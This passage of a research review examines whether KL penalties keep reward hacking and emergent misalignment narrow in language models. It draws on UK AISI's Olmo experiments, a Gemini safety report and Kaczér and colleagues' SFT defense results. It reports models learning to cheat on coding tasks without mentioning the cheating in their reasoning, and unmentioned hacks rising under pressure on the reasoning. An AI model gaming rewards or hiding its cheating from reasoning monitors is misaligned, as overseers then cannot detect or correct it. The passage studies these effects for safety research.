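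The researchers considered two other explanations, but neither accounts for the runs without the penalty. The starting model might simply prefer to write about honest problem-solving, but then Olmo 32B should have done so without the penalty as well. Or the model might have memorized three exploits that work everywhere and so had no need to reason about them, but the same exploits were available in the unpenalized runs. Memorization could still be part of the explanation, because it is one way for a model to become able to cheat without writing about it.

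UK AISI is unsure whether rewarding matching reasoning is wise, since a model might learn to satisfy the judge without giving an accurate account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which such pressure went wrong when a penalty for taking shortcuts (not a KL penalty) accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

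### Whether open cheating spreads further

Models whose reasoning matched their cheating had about three times the misalignment rate of models whose reasoning didn't. This was true of the model trained without a penalty and of the one trained with both the penalty and the reward for matching. The second model was trained with the same β as the low-misalignment run, so the penalty evidently did not limit misalignment just by keeping the policy's outputs closer to the reference.

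UK AISI suggests that a model may learn the bad behavior more deeply when it reasons openly about cheating, while a model that cheats without mentioning it may have memorized a trick. If so, a penalty that keeps an exploit narrow might also make the exploit harder to notice in the model's reasoning.

The results for Olmo 7B don't fit this account. Raising β from 0 to 0.02 substantially increased the mismatch in that model too, with similar rates of cheating, but its misalignment score went from 4.0% to 4.3%, when the account predicts a fall. The colleague test isn't very precise, though. If it used about 100 responses, as its whole-number percentages suggest, a result of 18% has a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 27%, so a modest effect is possible but a threefold drop is unlikely.

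Another exception comes from runs in which Golechha and colleagues first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, then described the exploits again in the prompt during RL. Olmo 32B learned to cheat without mentioning it, apparently with no KL penalty, since the team had set β to zero for its document-trained models. Even so, its misalignment score was 5.6%, close to the 5.7% and 6.3% of two Olmo 32B models that had only the documents. The documents complicate the comparison because they raised Olmo 32B's misalignment score even before RL.

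The wider sweep on Olmo 32B gives more support to the idea that β matters. With one style of prompt, the score was 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1. But 4.4% was still the third-highest score in the sweep, so even a penalty five times as strong as the main one didn't reliably prevent misalignment. Some of the difference between values of β may also come from how quickly the models learned to cheat.

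The misalignment tests may give better scores to models that hide their reasoning. Golechha and colleagues point out that misalignment is harder to detect in a model that doesn't write openly about its goals. Two models could be equally likely to frame a colleague, but the judge might find clearer evidence of intent in the one that explains its reasoning. Scoring only the models' actions would help separate a real reduction in misalignment from a change in what the model writes.

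The evidence from rewarding matching reasoning has a similar problem. The experiment kept β fixed, but the reward added an incentive to write about breaking the rules. That incentive could itself spread misalignment, even if matching reasoning doesn't when it arises naturally. A cleaner experiment would run many seeds with the same rewards and β, then compare runs that happen to differ in how often the model describes its cheating.

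Small details can also change how strong emergent misalignment appears. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment from narrow fine-tuning almost immediately. Most of that effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A KL penalty might likewise alter scores by changing the length or style of responses, without making the underlying behavior any narrower.

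### A penalty as a defense during SFT

Kaczér and colleagues varied the penalty over a much wider range, but almost all of their experiments used SFT. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to prevent broad misalignment without stopping customers from teaching the models new tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful examples from one of four areas: code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice. Their loss was the usual SFT loss plus β times the model's KL divergence from the original model on the same examples.

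They measured broad misalignment with 24 open-ended prompts and narrow misalignment with held-out questions from the training area. A high narrow score here indicates that the model has learned its task, even though that task is bad. The table averages their results over the four areas.

| β | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
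| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

A KL penalty with β = 0.03 reduced broad misalignment by 43% but narrow misalignment by only 4%. For the coding examples, the same β cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely affected the narrow task. These results are the clearest evidence in either set of experiments that a stronger penalty can limit how far a behavior spreads, not just how well the model learns it.

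The separation disappears at higher values of β. At β = 0.1, broad misalignment was 91% lower than without a penalty, but narrow misalignment was also lower, by almost half. At β = 0.3, the model had learned little of either. The pattern was similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.1, where broad misalignment fell from 30.3% to 2.8% and narrow misalignment from 44.4% to 18.7%.

Each figure comes from a single run per area, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the penalty only slows training. If narrow misalignment develops earlier in training than broad misalignment, stopping an unpenalized run early might give the same combination of scores as β = 0.03. Comparing the penalized models with earlier checkpoints of the unpenalized one, at equal narrow misalignment, would test this.

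Somewhat surprisingly, the penalty worked on general questions even though the team computed it only on the narrow training examples. In the experiments on forgetting, penalties that covered only the new task often did little to protect old abilities. The two problems may differ because emergent misalignment seems to come from a broad shift in the model's character, which should also show up in its answers to the training questions, where the penalty can discourage it directly. The loss of an old skill such as translation may not show up in those answers in the same way.

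### What the defense costs

To test whether the penalty would interfere with harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the usual symbols had new meanings. In one version, the plus and multiplication signs swapped meanings. Ordinary SFT raised the model's accuracy on the three altered versions to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty at β = 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On problems with the normal meanings, the penalized model scored 48%, compared with 37% for the model trained with ordinary SFT.

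The value of β alone doesn't explain such a complete failure. If the correct next token has a probability of 0.001 under the original model, and the code averages both parts of the loss over tokens, the loss at β = 0.1 is lowest when training raises that probability to about 0.97. The code may therefore have given the KL term more weight than the formula suggests, or the penalty may have slowed learning too much for a single pass through the data.

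The result was quite different on a more realistic task, in which the team trained the model to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Its score rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary SFT and to 44.6% with the penalty. The answers to these questions appear in the passages, so the original model may already have given them a reasonable probability. Arithmetic with redefined symbols, by contrast, requires the model to prefer answers it has learned to treat as wrong.

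Kaczér and colleagues also ran a small RL experiment, using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. They measured accuracy on 100 test problems and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 66.3% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 90.7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| GRPO, β = 1 | 61.3% |

The values of β that nearly eliminated broad misalignment in SFT would impair learning modestly to severely here. But the experiment measured only learning, so it doesn't show whether the same penalty would limit emergent misalignment in RL. UK AISI's main runs used a β of at most 0.02, and the same β may not constrain the model equally strongly in the two settings.

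In the SFT experiments, mixing in a small amount of harmless data gave a better balance than the penalty between reducing broad misalignment and preserving narrow misalignment. The best method added 5% of ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because a misaligned model assigned them much lower probability than an aligned one did. Broad misalignment averaged 1.0%, and narrow misalignment stayed at 36.3%, about the same as with no defense. But the penalty produced fewer incoherent answers to general questions, about 1% at β = 0.1, compared with 13% for the mixed data and 18% for the undefended model.

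### Forcing a narrow solution

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why the effects of narrow training spread. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in just one area, and the general solution is also more stable. An unconstrained model therefore tends to find the general solution, even though the training examples cover only one kind of bad behavior.

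In those fine-tuning experiments, a KL penalty suppressed the spread of misalignment, but a small amount of further training without the penalty was enough to make the misalignment generalize. Such further training is a more demanding test than measuring a model's behavior at the end of training, and UK AISI's cheating models have not been tested this way. A model that cheats only on coding problems under a KL penalty might become more broadly misaligned if its developers continued training it without one.

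If the narrow solution requires a larger change to the weights, a KL penalty that forces the model to find that solution could keep its outputs closer to the reference model's while moving its weights further away.
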